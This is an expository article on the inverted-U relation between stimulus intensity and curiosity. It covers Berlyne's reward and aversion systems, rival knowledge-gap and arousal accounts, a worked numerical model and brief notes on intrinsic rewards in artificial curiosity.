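# The inverted-U relation between stimulus intensity and curiosity: reward and aversion systems, rival explanations, and use in artificial curiosity

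## What the curve relates: stimulation, arousal and curiosity

Curiosity is, roughly, the wish to know or perceive something. Psychologists have no agreed definition of it, but Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, call it a drive state for information, much as hunger is a drive for food. Many psychologists have held that curiosity follows an inverted-U relation: as something becomes more novel, complex or uncertain, people grow more curious about it up to a middle point, then less curious. Some writers call the curve "bell-shaped", though it needs only a single peak and need not be symmetrical. A popular explanation of the fall is that one system in the mind makes moderate stimulation rewarding, but a second system, which makes strong stimulation unpleasant, eventually overtakes it. Computer scientists have also used the curve in programs that decide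 on their own what to explore.

The inverted-U curve stands for more than one claim, because psychologists have drawn it with quite different quantities on its two axes. Much of the argument about it depends on which quantities they chose.

### From the strength of a sensation to its novelty

The curve goes back to Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, who proposed in 1874 that sensations are pleasant at medium strength and unpleasant when strong. Music, for example, gives little pleasure when it is too faint to follow and more at a comfortable volume, but it hurts right beside the loudspeakers.

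Wundt's favourite example was taste. In *Simple Feelings*, a chapter of his later *Outlines of Psychology*, he observed that a sweet taste gradually turns from agreeable to disagreeable as it gets stronger. For certain smells and tastes he described the full Wundt curve, in which pleasure rises to a maximum as the sensation strengthens, falls to zero at medium strength, and gives way to displeasure that grows until the sensation can get no stronger. Since pleasure peaks before medium strength, "pleasant at medium strength" is a rather loose summary of the curve. Wundt did not expect the full curve to show up equally well for every sense. He thought habit had widened the neutral zone for pressure, heat and cold so much that increasing their strength reliably produces only displeasure. Later measurements of taste fit the curve fairly well for salt and sour, but most people go on liking sweetness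 at high strengths.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne gave the curve a new horizontal axis in his 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal and Curiosity*. *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish translation of his 1966 *Science* article, separates psychophysical properties of a stimulus, such as brightness or loudness, from ecological properties, which tie it to bodily harm or satisfaction. Neither kind explained very well what animals and people chose to explore when nothing practical was at stake. Properties that come from comparing a stimulus with other stimuli, past or present, did explain it. Berlyne called these collative variables, from "collate". Novelty is one of them, because a doorbell's novelty, unlike its loudness, depends on whether the listener has heard it before.

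Novelty is the simplest of them. Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, lists Berlyne's three criteria: a stimulus is more novel the less often a person has encountered it, the longer ago they last did, and the less it resembles things they have encountered before. A fruit they have never tasted is completely novel. A song they last heard a week ago is still somewhat novel, while a song that ended a minute ago has very little novelty.

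Surprise, unlike novelty, requires an expectation. One stimulus leads a person to expect something and the next contradicts it, as when a suitcase that looks full turns out to be very light. A stranger's face in a crowd is novel but unsurprising, while a brother's face at a foreign airport is surprising even though it is familiar. Berlyne also described incongruity, in which parts of a single stimulus clash, as in a drawing of a bird with hooves.

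Complexity is the variety within a pattern. It increases with the number of distinguishable parts and with how much they differ, and it decreases when a person perceives several parts as a unit. A street map is more complex than a road sign. A brick wall has hundreds of parts but is not very complex, because people see them as one texture.

Uncertainty arises when a person cannot tell which of several things is the case or will happen. Here Berlyne borrowed a measure from information theory. One lists the possibilities, gives each a probability $p_i$, and computes the entropy

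$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. Entropy grows with the number of possibilities and with how evenly the probability spreads over them, and Berlyne found that curiosity did the same. He showed people literary quotations with two or three possible authors, and told them how many out of a hundred teachers had picked each name. People were more curious with three names than with two, and more curious the more evenly the teachers' votes were split.

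Conflict occurs when one stimulus arouses incompatible responses. A growling puppy makes a child want both to stroke it and to back away. Conflict is greater when the competing responses are more numerous, stronger, closer to equal in strength, and harder to combine. Berlyne suspected that conflict underlay all the other collative variables, and one of his results supported this. When he gave people questions about invertebrate animals, they most wanted answers about the animals they knew best. He had predicted this, reasoning that a familiar idea calls up more and stronger associations, and so more of them that clash. If novelty alone drove curiosity, people would have most wanted answers about the animals they knew least.

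Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, use "stimulus intensity" for the combined strength of a stimulus's collative variables. The phrase is convenient but slightly misleading, because it suggests physical strength, as in Wundt's work. Using it also requires some way to add surprise to complexity, and Wu lists the interactions between collative variables among the field's open problems.

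### Arousal potential and hedonic value

Arousal, in this literature, is how awake, alert or excited an animal is at a given moment. Physiologists measure it by the brain's electrical activity, skin conductance, muscle tension, circulation, breathing and pupil width. Berlyne and his colleagues found that the skin's response to a picture shrank as they repeated the picture, and grew with surprise, complexity, incongruity and conflict. So the collative variables seemed to work, at least in part, by raising arousal.

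His version of the curve therefore plots hedonic value against arousal potential. Arousal potential, on the horizontal axis, is everything about a stimulus that tends to raise arousal, including loudness and the smell of food as well as novelty. Hedonic value, on the vertical axis, covers both how pleasant people judge a stimulus to be and how well it rewards behaviour, meaning how hard an animal will work to get it again.

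The same stimulus can affect a calm animal and an excited one differently. Berlyne discovered this by accident when a lack of space forced him to house some of his rats next to a room full of noisy machinery. The rats could press a bar to brighten a light or sound a buzzer for one second. Rats from the noisy quarters pressed more for the stimulus they already knew, while rats from a quiet room pressed more for the new one. He then tried to reproduce the difference by injecting rats with methamphetamine, a stimulant. In a 15-minute training session, the drugged rats averaged 9.0 presses for a familiar change of light and 3.9 for a novel one. Rats given only salt water averaged 4.8 presses for the familiar change and 11.7 for the novel one.

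Berlyne explained the results by proposing that reward value is an inverted-U function of how much a stimulus raises arousal, and that an already aroused animal passes the peak sooner. The results fit this explanation, but they cover only two levels of novelty, which is too few to show a curve. A simpler rule, that agitated rats prefer what they know, would fit them just as well.

### Kinds of curiosity, kinds of exploration

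Berlyne also distinguished perceptual from epistemic curiosity, and nearly everyone has kept the distinction. Perceptual curiosity draws the senses to a new or puzzling stimulus, such as an odd noise in the attic, and fades as one goes on looking or listening. Epistemic curiosity, which Berlyne thought mainly human, is the wish for knowledge that one can store and use later, as when a reader wonders who wrote an anonymous poem.

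The other distinction is between specific exploration, in which an animal or person seeks a particular piece of missing information, and diversive exploration, in which any source with enough novelty or variety will do. Kidd and Hayden give monkeys that work at mechanical puzzles without any food reward as an example of specific curiosity, and rats that prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze as an example of diversive curiosity. Boredom strongly encourages diversive exploration. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, describes an experiment in which researchers paid students $20 a day, far more than they could otherwise earn, to lie still and see, hear and touch almost nothing. After four to eight hours the students grew unhappy and wanted stimulation of nearly any kind. The researchers offered some of them a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol,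 and a student might ask for it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours.

Berlyne reserved the word "curiosity" for the discomfort of lacking information, which drives specific exploration. He thought diversive exploration seemed to have motives quite separate from curiosity, and he fitted his inverted U to the reward value of stimuli in diversive exploration. Wu instead puts curiosity itself on the vertical axis and presents this as Berlyne's own theory. In this version, too little stimulation brings boredom, too much brings anxiety, and only a moderate amount brings curiosity. Sun and colleagues draw the curve the same way. The two uses of "curiosity" refer to different things, since someone who badly wants to know a medical test result is very curious in Berlyne's sense but is not enjoying it at all.

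### What goes on each axis

Researchers have reported peaks for several pairs of quantities.

| Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell or taste | Pleasantness | Rises, falls, ends in displeasure | *Simple Feelings* |
| Complexity of a picture | Looking time | Rises, then falls at extreme complexity | Berlyne |
| Blur of a picture | Readiness to press a key for the sharp version | Highest at middling blur (early results) | Berlyne |
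| Mismatch between a sound and the sounds an infant knows | Infant's attention | Highest at moderate mismatch | Kidd and Hayden, from a 1976 study |
| Confidence in one's answer to a trivia question | Wish to know the answer | Highest at middling confidence | Kidd and Hayden, from a 2009 study |

These five curves relate different pairs of quantities. A curve found for one pair need not hold for another, and in some cases it demonstrably doesn't.

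Berlyne showed people two pictures and asked which they would like to see again. They tended to choose the more complex one after a glimpse of a second or less, and the simpler one after three seconds or more. He thought a glimpse leaves curiosity unsatisfied, while a longer look satisfies it, so that people then choose by taste. People also tended to rate pictures that drew specific exploration as more "interesting" and those that drew diversive exploration as more "pleasing". If interest and pleasantness differ in this way, we can infer little from a peak in pleasantness about where interest peaks, or whether it does.

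Surprise predicts pleasure even less well. *Quantitative and Qualitative Sources of Affect* reports an experiment with positive and negative stories whose endings varied in how unexpected they were. People gave very different pleasantness ratings to good and bad endings that they had judged equally unexpected. No curve that plots pleasantness against unexpectedness alone can account for this difference.

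Curiosity can also peak along one measure while rising steadily with another. When someone guesses the answer to a trivia question, the entropy of "right or wrong" is highest, at 1 bit, if they give the guess a 50 per cent chance of being right. At 10 or 90 per cent confidence, it is 0.47 bits. A person whose curiosity always rose with this uncertainty would still show an inverted U when curiosity was plotted against confidence. Berlyne's account of the blurred pictures has the same form. At middling blur, people begin to find words for what they see but cannot yet recognise it, so they have many rival guesses. In both cases, curiosity can fall without anything becoming unpleasant.

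Whether the curve's fall appears also depends on the range of complexity tested. With fairly simple pictures, Berlyne consistently found that people looked longer at the more complex of a pair. The fall appeared only in experiments that included much more elaborate pictures. The location of the peak also varied greatly between individuals and groups. In the infant studies he reviews, newborns looked longest at a 2-by-2 chequerboard, eight-week-olds preferred one of intermediate complexity, and 20-week-olds preferred a 24-by-24 board. Eyesight alone does not explain the shift, since eight-week-olds can tell the finest board from plain grey. Averaging over people with different peaks can hide or distort the curve, so the better tests look for a rise and fall within one person.

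Two similar curves are easy to confuse with this one. Under the Yerkes–Dodson law, people and animals perform a task best at a moderate level of arousal, which is lower for hard tasks than for easy ones. The law doesn't predict what they will want to look at. Hebb's curve also has arousal on the horizontal axis, but its vertical axis is how effectively the senses guide behaviour. He went on to infer that mild stimulation attracts and strong stimulation repels, and that threat and puzzles are attractive up to a point, which is close to Berlyne's view. But he attributed the fall in the curve to excessive arousal triggering irrelevant responses and disrupting the pattern of behaviour, not to a separate aversion system.

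### Curious machines, and four explanations of the peak

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This reward normally comes from its task, like points in a game. An intrinsic reward is an extra reward that the agent computes for itself, for example from how novel a situation is. Sun and colleagues treat it as the machine's version of curiosity.

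Whether a designer should make that reward peak at middling novelty depends partly on why the peak occurs in people, which psychologists explain in four main ways. The two-system account is that moderate stimulation activates a reward system, while stronger stimulation also activates an aversion system, which has a higher threshold and eventually outweighs the reward system. The knowledge account is that people become curious when they notice an information gap between what they know and what they want to know, and someone who knows almost nothing about a subject has trouble noticing one. The learning account is that learners choose activities in which their predictions or skills are improving fastest, so a preference for middling difficulty is a by-product. The appraisal account is that people take an interest in what they judge to be new and think they can understand, and lose interest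 when understanding seems out of reach.

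## The two-system account: reward first, then aversion

Of the four explanations, the two-system account deals most directly with the part of Wundt's curve below zero. People sometimes back away from very strange or confusing things rather than just losing interest in them. Someone who hears an unfamiliar noise downstairs at night may badly want to know what it was and still stay in bed. On this account, one process draws them towards the noise while another pushes them away, and what they do depends on which is stronger.

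### Berlyne's two systems

To explain the behaviour of his rats, Berlyne treated reward value as a single inverted-U function of how much a stimulus raises arousal. He later split this function in two. In the later model, as described in *Critical Review of State-Trait Curiosity Test Development* (Boyle, 1983), the central nervous system has separate reward and aversion systems, which respond to increases in arousal of different sizes.

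A stimulus with almost no arousal potential, such as a blank wall, activates neither system, and its hedonic value is close to zero. With a little more novelty or complexity, the stimulus passes the reward system's threshold and becomes pleasant. The reward system then strengthens quickly until it nears its ceiling, where extra novelty adds hardly any reward. The aversion system has a higher threshold, so it becomes active only at a higher arousal potential. It also has a higher ceiling, so it can eventually outweigh the reward system. Hedonic value is the strength of reward minus the strength of aversion, and plotting it against arousal potential gives the Wundt curve.

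In this model, a stimulus never becomes less rewarding as it gets more complex, but at high complexity aversion cancels the reward. This is the main difference from the other three accounts, in which very complex stimuli stop being attractive.

Berlyne also described two routes to pleasure. One is a moderate rise in arousal, which he called an "arousal boost", as when a driver turns on the radio during a dull journey. The other is an "arousal jag", in which arousal rises uncomfortably high and then drops quickly, bringing relief. Ghost trains and detective stories seem to rely on this relief. So does the satisfaction of curiosity, if curiosity is the discomfort of lacking information, as Berlyne thought.

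Relief makes the curve harder to test. The curve gives the value of a stimulus at each level of arousal potential, but relief depends on a change in level. People may therefore choose a stimulus at the unpleasant end of the curve because they expect the discomfort to pass soon. If someone picks up a baffling puzzle, we can't tell from that choice alone whether they enjoy being baffled or are looking forward to the solution.

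### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but they make it easier to see which part of the model does what. Let $x$ be stimulus intensity, from 0 to 1, and let reward $R$ and aversion $A$ each follow an S-shaped curve:

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(x-0.3)}} \qquad A(x)=\frac{1.3}{1+e^{-10(x-0.6)}}$$

Reward has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of it at $x=0.3$. Aversion has a ceiling of 1.3 and reaches half of it at $x=0.6$. These halfway points are the thresholds, although each system is slightly active below its own. The 10 sets how steeply both curves rise.

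At $x=0.1$ the difference $R-A$ is about 0.11. It peaks at about 0.585 when $x$ is 0.43, crosses zero near 0.71, and falls to about −0.24 at 0.9.

The curve peaks where aversion starts to grow faster than reward, although aversion is still much weaker there (0.20 against 0.79). Aversion overtakes reward only at 0.71, where the curve crosses zero. Between these two points is a wide range of stimuli that people still like, though less than they like simpler ones.

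Two systems can also explain a difference in behaviour that a single curve can't. In the example, the net value is close to zero at both $x=0$ and $x=0.71$. At $x=0$ both systems are nearly inactive, so the person is indifferent and wanders off. At $x=0.71$ both are at about 0.98, so the person is torn and hovers, approaches, retreats and comes back. A theory that uses only the net value should predict the same behaviour in both cases.

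The peak and the negative tail depend on different features of the two systems. In the table below, only the aversion curve changes.

| Aversion threshold | Aversion ceiling | Peak of the difference | Value at very high intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.585 at $x=0.43$ | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.390 at $x=0.37$ | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.635 at $x=0.45$ | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.720 at $x=0.49$ | 0.4 |
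| 0.3 | 1.3 | None: falls throughout | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | None: rises throughout | 0.4 |

At very high intensity, a stimulus's value is the reward ceiling minus the aversion ceiling, so it is negative only if aversion has the higher ceiling. If the ceilings are equal, people are indifferent to very intense stimuli, and if the aversion ceiling is lower, they still mildly like them.

The peak depends mainly on the thresholds. If the two thresholds coincide, one curve is a scaled copy of the other, and their difference only rises or only falls. If reward has the lower threshold, even a gap of about 0.03 produces a small peak when the aversion ceiling is 1.3. If aversion has the lower threshold, the difference dips and then rises, which is the Wundt curve upside down. All this assumes the two curves are equally steep. If aversion rises more steeply than reward, there can be a peak even when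 the thresholds coincide.

This flexibility is a strength, but it also makes an inverted U only weak evidence for two underlying systems. With two thresholds, two ceilings and two slopes to adjust, the model can fit almost any curve with a single peak, and quite a few without one. Showing that reward and aversion change separately would be better evidence.

### Curiosity paired with anxiety

In 1994 the psychologists Spielberger and Starr proposed that the reward system produces curiosity, which they considered pleasant, and the aversion system produces anxiety. Byman (2001), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, lists several earlier researchers, including Berlyne, who had argued that novelty and complexity arouse fear or anxiety at the same time as curiosity. On this view, exploration is a compromise between wanting to inspect a thing and wanting to get away from it.

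An earlier proposal by the psychologist Hy Day used a single scale. According to Boyle's summary, Day matched curiosity to moderate arousal and anxiety to high arousal, so a person would pass from curiosity to anxiety as arousal increased. Spielberger and a colleague, Butler, had already proposed a two-factor alternative in 1971. With two factors, a person can be curious and anxious at once, as many people probably are before a first parachute jump.

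*Affective outcomes in superficial and intimate interactions* (Kashdan and Roberts, 2006) describes what Spielberger and Starr expected at three levels of stimulus intensity. At low intensity, curiosity dominates, and people look for something more novel or exciting than what they are doing. At moderate intensity, high curiosity combines with mild anxiety, and people become absorbed in exploring the stimulus. At high intensity, the urge to explore conflicts with the urge to flee. Byman adds that people avoid the stimulus when anxiety is much stronger than curiosity.

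This offers an explanation of why people investigate a puzzling object when they could leave it alone. Investigating makes the object less novel and less uncertain, which moves it left along the curve. Spielberger and Starr argued that from a moderately high starting point this removes some of the anxiety, while "the pleasantness associated with high curiosity remains unchanged". In the worked example, reward changes little. When intensity drops from 0.6 to 0.5, reward falls only from 0.95 to 0.88, because it was already close to its ceiling, while aversion falls from 0.65 to 0.35. The net value therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.53, so the object becomes more enjoyable as the person learns about it.

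Byman points out that if this is right, there seems to be no need for a separate drive of specific curiosity, because the same two emotions produce both kinds of exploration. People seek more stimulation when its level is below the peak of the curve and reduce it when the level is above.

Berlyne took curiosity to be a discomfort that exploring relieves, whereas Spielberger and Starr treat curiosity as pleasant and any discomfort as anxiety. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour in front of a puzzling object, but Berlyne's sometimes seems a more natural description of what the person feels. Someone who can't remember an actor's name, for example, may find this maddening, but it would be odd to call them anxious.

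Kashdan and Roberts provide some evidence that the pleasant and unpleasant reactions are separate. In their first study, 104 students each talked to a friendly stranger of the same sex, who was secretly working for the researchers. The two took turns asking and answering questions that gradually became more personal. Students who were more curious by temperament felt more positive emotions afterward, such as excitement and enthusiasm, while more socially anxious students felt more negative ones, such as nervousness and shame. Both links held after the researchers adjusted for the other trait. These separate links would be harder to explain if curiosity and anxiety were just the middle and the top of one scale.

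Their second study fits the account less well. It randomly assigned pairs of male and female students to either a conversation designed to create closeness or a session of small talk. The socially anxious students reported more negative feelings than the others after small talk, but not after the intimate conversation. If personal questions from a stranger are the more intense stimulus, as seems likely, an overactive aversion system should have had its largest effect in the intimate conversation. Perhaps small talk is more uncertain, since it has no list of questions to follow. Two kinds of conversation are also too few to trace a curve.

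Kashdan and Roberts also object that Spielberger and Starr left out lasting differences between people. They cite a 1978 study by Peters, in which observers recorded who spoke up over eight college classes. Students with more curious temperaments asked more questions, while an anxious temperament made no difference. Anxiety did affect how often students answered the teacher's questions, but curiosity had no effect. When students found the teacher threatening, they were all reluctant to answer at first. The less anxious students got used to it over the semester and came to answer more than five times as often as the anxious ones.

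### The version in Sun, Qian and Miao

Sun and colleagues used Spielberger and Starr's two systems as a basis for artificial curiosity. They assume first that curiosity is a primary drive, meaning that it doesn't derive from hunger, thirst or another basic drive. Second, they assume that a stimulus induces curiosity, and that some combination of collative variables measures the strength of that stimulus. Third, they assume that curiosity can bring both pleasant feelings and an unpleasant sense of deprivation, and that the balance between them depends on the degree of curiosity.

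Their diagram shows a reward curve, an "anxiety aversion" curve and the difference between them. They attribute the shape of the difference to the same features as in the worked example, namely the two systems' different thresholds, growth rates and maximum levels. Reward levels off lower than aversion, so the most intense stimuli are unpleasant on balance and people avoid them.

Sun and colleagues add that people differ in how sensitive they are to reward and to anxiety, so no single level of intensity is best for everyone. This answers part of Kashdan and Roberts's objection. In the worked example, if an anxious person's aversion threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.6, their peak moves from 0.43 to about 0.37, and its height drops from 0.585 to about 0.39. The point where they start to dislike things falls from 0.71 to 0.60. So anxious people should prefer simpler things than others do, and should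 enjoy their favourite level less.

A stronger reward system should mostly make the peak higher. Raising the reward ceiling from 1 to 1.3 lifts the peak's height to about 0.83 but moves its position only from 0.43 to 0.45. If these settings are anything like the real ones, anxious people should differ from others mostly in which level of novelty they like best, while people who are highly sensitive to reward should differ mostly in how much they like it. Checking for both patterns would be a much more demanding test of the two systems than looking for an inverted U, because each trait should produce its own pattern.

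The evidence that Sun and colleagues give for the diagram is weaker than the diagram suggests. They cite a 2009 study of how monkeys' dopamine systems responded to rewards as validation of Berlyne's theory. Such a study supports at most the reward half of the theory, because it doesn't show when aversion begins. They also cite the theory that people are curious about manageable gaps in their knowledge and discouraged by very large ones. But that theory explains the fall in curiosity without an aversion system, so it isn't evidence for one.

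Sun and colleagues also leave out the effects of hunger, thirst and fear for simplicity, though they acknowledge that these affect curiosity. Omitting hunger seems harmless, but omitting fear is harder to justify because anxiety produces the whole downward slope in their model. An unfamiliar fruit and an equally novel snake should get the same place on their curve, yet most people would handle only the fruit.

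### What repetition does to simple and complex patterns

The two-system account predicts how repetition changes a pattern's appeal. Each time people see a pattern, it becomes less novel, so repeated showings should move it to the left along the curve. The effect on its appeal depends on where it starts. A simple pattern should lose its appeal steadily, while a complex one should become more appealing before it becomes less so. In the worked example, a simple pattern starts at 0.3 with a value of 0.44, which falls to 0.11 when the pattern reaches 0.1. A complex pattern starts at 0.6 with a value of 0.30, which rises to 0.585 at 0.43 and then drops to about 0.25 at 0.2.

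Berlyne's *Novelty, Complexity, and Hedonic Value* (1970) reported five experiments on this question. As the curve predicts, simple patterns lost appeal with repetition, while complex ones first gained appeal and then lost it.

This is better evidence than a peak across a set of different pictures. Pictures that differ in complexity usually differ in other ways too, and people may prefer the middling ones for their colours or subjects. When the appeal of a single pattern rises and then falls, the pattern itself has not changed. The results also count against two simpler rules. Complex patterns should have lost appeal from the start if people just liked whatever was new, and simple patterns should have gained appeal if people just liked whatever was familiar.

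However, Berlyne's participants rated how pleasing the patterns were, not how curious they were about them. His own work showed that people tend to find some pictures interesting and others pleasing. The participants may well have been most curious about a complex pattern the first time they saw it, when they liked it least. In that case, their curiosity would have fallen steadily while their liking rose and fell.

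The ratings also don't show that aversion was involved, because a rating measures only the net effect of reward and aversion. A complex pattern may get a low rating at first because it is unpleasant to look at, or because people haven't yet made sense of it and so get little reward from it. The second explanation needs only the reward system, and it predicts the same rise in ratings as people work the pattern out and the same fall once there is nothing left to work out. To choose between the two explanations, a researcher would have to measure aversion separately, for instance by checking whether people look away from a new complex pattern or show signs of stress.

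Patterns are also rather gentle stimuli. Boyle notes that Berlyne's experiments relied mostly on flat visual images and usually measured how long people looked at them. Even an elaborate pattern would probably drive few people away, so these experiments provide evidence about the middle of the curve but little about the far end, where aversion is supposed to outweigh reward.

### The trouble with arousal

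Berlyne later retreated from the view that arousal causes the pleasure and displeasure, and there were good reasons to doubt it. Boyle argues that psychologists can't simply equate motives with levels of arousal, partly because "arousal" covers at least two things, activity in the brain's cortex and activity in the nerves that control the heart, sweat glands and so on, which are largely independent. A person could be highly aroused by one measure and calm by the other, and it isn't clear which measure should go on the horizontal axis.

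Boyle's other reason concerns the left-hand end of the curve, where the model predicts that a person with almost nothing to see or hear should feel almost no pleasure or displeasure. In the worked example, aversion at $x=0$ is about 0.003. Yet people in sensory deprivation experiments can become anxious, and the students whom Hebb described grew unhappy within hours. Boyle suggests that the reaction depends on how people judge their situation, so in the same empty room one person may become restless and look for something to do, while another becomes frightened. Neither system, as Berlyne defined them, explains why too little stimulation should be unpleasant. Day believed that monotony itself raises arousal, which might explain it, but then a blank wall would have a high arousal potential, and we couldn't tell where a stimulus belonged on the axis by looking at it.

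The two systems don't strictly need arousal. Novelty and complexity might act on reward and aversion directly, with arousal only rising alongside. The worked example would stay the same, because $x$ there is just the intensity of the stimulus. But arousal gave the theory a common unit, since loudness, novelty, complexity and the smell of food could all be measured by how much they raise it. Without that unit, we again have the problem of how to add surprise to complexity.

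*The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven psychological accounts of why curiosity peaks at intermediate knowledge. It lists Berlyne's account under "conflict" rather than under reward and aversion, because of his idea that curiosity comes from competing responses.

Gustafsson, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Burdett (2024) return to arousal in *A shared "optimal-level of arousal"*, a short commentary on a theory that treats novelty as something people need. They argue that too much novelty is overstimulating and can seem like mere noise, so people need the right amount of arousal, whatever its source. They propose an updated model in which people explore mainly to keep their arousal near its best level.

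Their main change is to count arousal from the surroundings as well as from the stimulus. A familiar room adds little arousal, so people can enjoy something new, while an unfamiliar room adds so much that they prefer something they know. This fits Berlyne's finding that rats worked harder for the familiar light or sound when they lived next to noisy machinery.

Gustafsson and colleagues also cite studies in which a happy mood or comforting company made people and animals more willing to approach new things, while physical stress made them return to familiar ones. They suggest that processing a stimulus uses mental capacity, and that mood changes how much is available. They add that people think in broader categories when focused on growth than when focused on security, and that broader categories make a new thing more likely to seem familiar. *Riding the elephant in the room* (Ibáñez de Aldecoa,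 Burdett and Gustafsson, 2022) sets out the same model at greater length and defines a stimulus as too complex for a person when processing it takes more resources than that person has at the time. This would help explain why newborns prefer familiar things and older infants prefer new and complex ones.

The updated model also explains boredom better than the two-system account. An under-stimulated person is below their best level of stimulation, so they have a reason to seek more. If their surroundings offer none, they can produce it themselves by fidgeting, daydreaming or making something. Gustafsson and colleagues think some creativity comes from this.

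The update has no separate aversion system and doesn't seem to need one. People turn away from novelty when their total stimulation is already too high for them. This makes the model simpler than Berlyne's in one respect, but at least as easy to fit to any result. If someone prefers the familiar option, researchers can always suppose that the person's surroundings were too stimulating, or that the person was tired or in a bad mood. The model is more informative when researchers fix these conditions in advance, for example by giving the same people the same choice in a familiar room and a strange one, and predicting which way their preference will move.

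## The knowledge account: curiosity needs a gap one can see

Gustafsson and colleagues explain the fall in curiosity without an aversion system, but they still attribute it to too much stimulation. The knowledge account requires neither assumption. People at the far end of the curve may just know too little to notice what is missing, or to care about it. Someone who has never played chess can see only pieces on a board in a world championship position, while a club player sees that White has left the queen undefended and wants to know why.

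On this account, curiosity falls towards zero at the highest stimulus intensities, but nothing makes it turn into aversion. The beginner loses interest in the chess position but doesn't try to avoid it.

### Strong answers that disagree

One of the clearest versions of this idea is Berlyne's own. In the 1950s, before his two-system model, he proposed that curiosity comes from conflict between incompatible responses, which can be movements, predictions, guesses or names for what one is looking at. Ten and colleagues write the proposal as

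$$C \propto \bar{E}(R)\cdot H(R)$$

Here $C$ is curiosity, $\bar{E}(R)$ is the average strength of the responses that come to mind, and $H(R)$ is their entropy. Each response's probability in the entropy is its strength divided by the total strength of all the responses.

Suppose three people try to say which planet is the hottest. The strengths below are invented.

| What comes to mind | Average strength | Entropy (bits) | Curiosity |
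|---|---|---|---|
| Novice: four planets at 0.05 each | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Amateur: Venus and Mercury at 0.6 each | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Astronomer: Venus at 0.9, Mercury at 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The novice is the most uncertain of the three, but none of the four planets comes to mind strongly. The astronomer has a strong answer and hardly any doubt. The amateur is the most curious, so the curve has a peak even though the formula has no term for unpleasantness.

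Under the formula, if $n$ equally strong answers share a fixed total strength, curiosity is proportional to $\log_2(n)/n$. That is 0.5 for two answers, 0.53 for three, 0.5 again for four and 0.375 for eight, so adding answers raises curiosity slightly at first and then lowers it. This fits Berlyne's finding that three possible authors for a quotation made people more curious than two, although by the formula a fourth should already have lowered their curiosity slightly.

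The formula doesn't need arousal, so it avoids the problem of how to measure arousal. But it has its own measurement problem, because nobody can directly observe the strength of an unspoken guess.

### What people know and what they want to know

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, proposed that curiosity is a kind of feeling of deprivation that arises when a person perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. He thought earlier theories had failed to explain why curiosity is intense but passes quickly, why it makes people impulsive, and why the answer often disappoints them.

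The gap is what a person wants to know minus what they know. If the amount they wanted to know were fixed, complete ignorance would leave the largest gap. Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, assume instead that a little knowledge sharply raises the amount a person wants to know. Suppose there are 100 facts worth knowing about Ming porcelain. Someone who knows none of them may want to know none, so they have no gap. After an hour in a museum they know 5 and want to know 40, a gap of 35. A collector who knows 90 and wants to know all 100 has a gap of only 10. The peak comes entirely from how fast the wish to know grows at the start, and the theory assumes this growth without deriving it from anything more basic.

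In 2018 Golman and Loewenstein published a formal version of the theory. Ten and colleagues reduce its account of curiosity to

$$C \propto w\cdot H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the person's uncertainty about some question and $w$ is how much attention the question gets. The formula is Ten and colleagues' own reading, since Golman and Loewenstein never wrote curiosity in quite this way. Attention increases with the question's importance and with surprise, and both can grow as a person learns more, while uncertainty shrinks. The product is then small at both ends, much as in Berlyne's formula.

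The 2018 theory also includes how pleasant or unpleasant a belief is to hold, which Berlyne's formula leaves out. Someone may avoid opening a letter from the hospital for a week because of the news it might contain, even if the letter is very simple.

Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, object that information gaps can explain curiosity only about things people already know something about. In a wholly unfamiliar environment, a person would see no gaps and so would not be curious about anything. This seems wrong for infants, who explore a world they know almost nothing about. The objection is weaker if the theory covers only epistemic curiosity, such as the wish to know who wrote a poem, and something else explains the attraction of strange sights and sounds.

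### Almost knowing

Metcalfe, Vuorre and colleagues, in *Curiosity*, test a rival view that puts the peak much closer to full knowledge. They hold that people are most curious when they feel they almost know the answer, a state they call the region of proximal learning. In Ten and colleagues' notation,

$$C \propto (1-AR)\cdot g(F)$$

where $F$ is the feeling of knowing the answer and $g$ is a function that climbs faster and faster as $F$ grows. $AR$ is 1 if the person has retrieved the answer and 0 if they haven't. Curiosity therefore climbs steadily and drops straight to zero once the answer arrives. People are often unsure whether the answer in their head is the right one, however, and this doubt blurs the drop. The result looks like an inverted U with a late peak.

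The fourth formula comes from the psychologist John Atkinson, who in 1957 was trying to explain which goals people choose. If $P$ is a person's estimate of their chance of success, and harder goals are more satisfying to achieve, the attraction of a goal is proportional to

$$P(1-P)$$

The chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure is 0.25 when success has a 50 per cent chance, and 0.09 when it has a 10 or 90 per cent chance. Ten and colleagues suggest this model suits large decisions, such as whether to take up the piano, where people aren't weighing up rival answers. People won't start if they think mastery is impossible or if they already play well. Atkinson's full model also allows the opposite pattern, in which people prefer very easy or very hard goals.

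The theories disagree most clearly about tip-of-the-tongue states, in which someone feels sure they know a word but can't produce it.

| Theory | Where curiosity peaks | Curiosity with a word on the tip of the tongue |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Several strong, evenly matched answers | Low, unless wrong words compete |
| Information gap | An open question that has the person's attention | High, if the missing word holds attention |
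| Region of proximal learning | Just short of knowing | Highest of all |
| Atkinson | An even chance of success | Low, if the person is sure the word will come |

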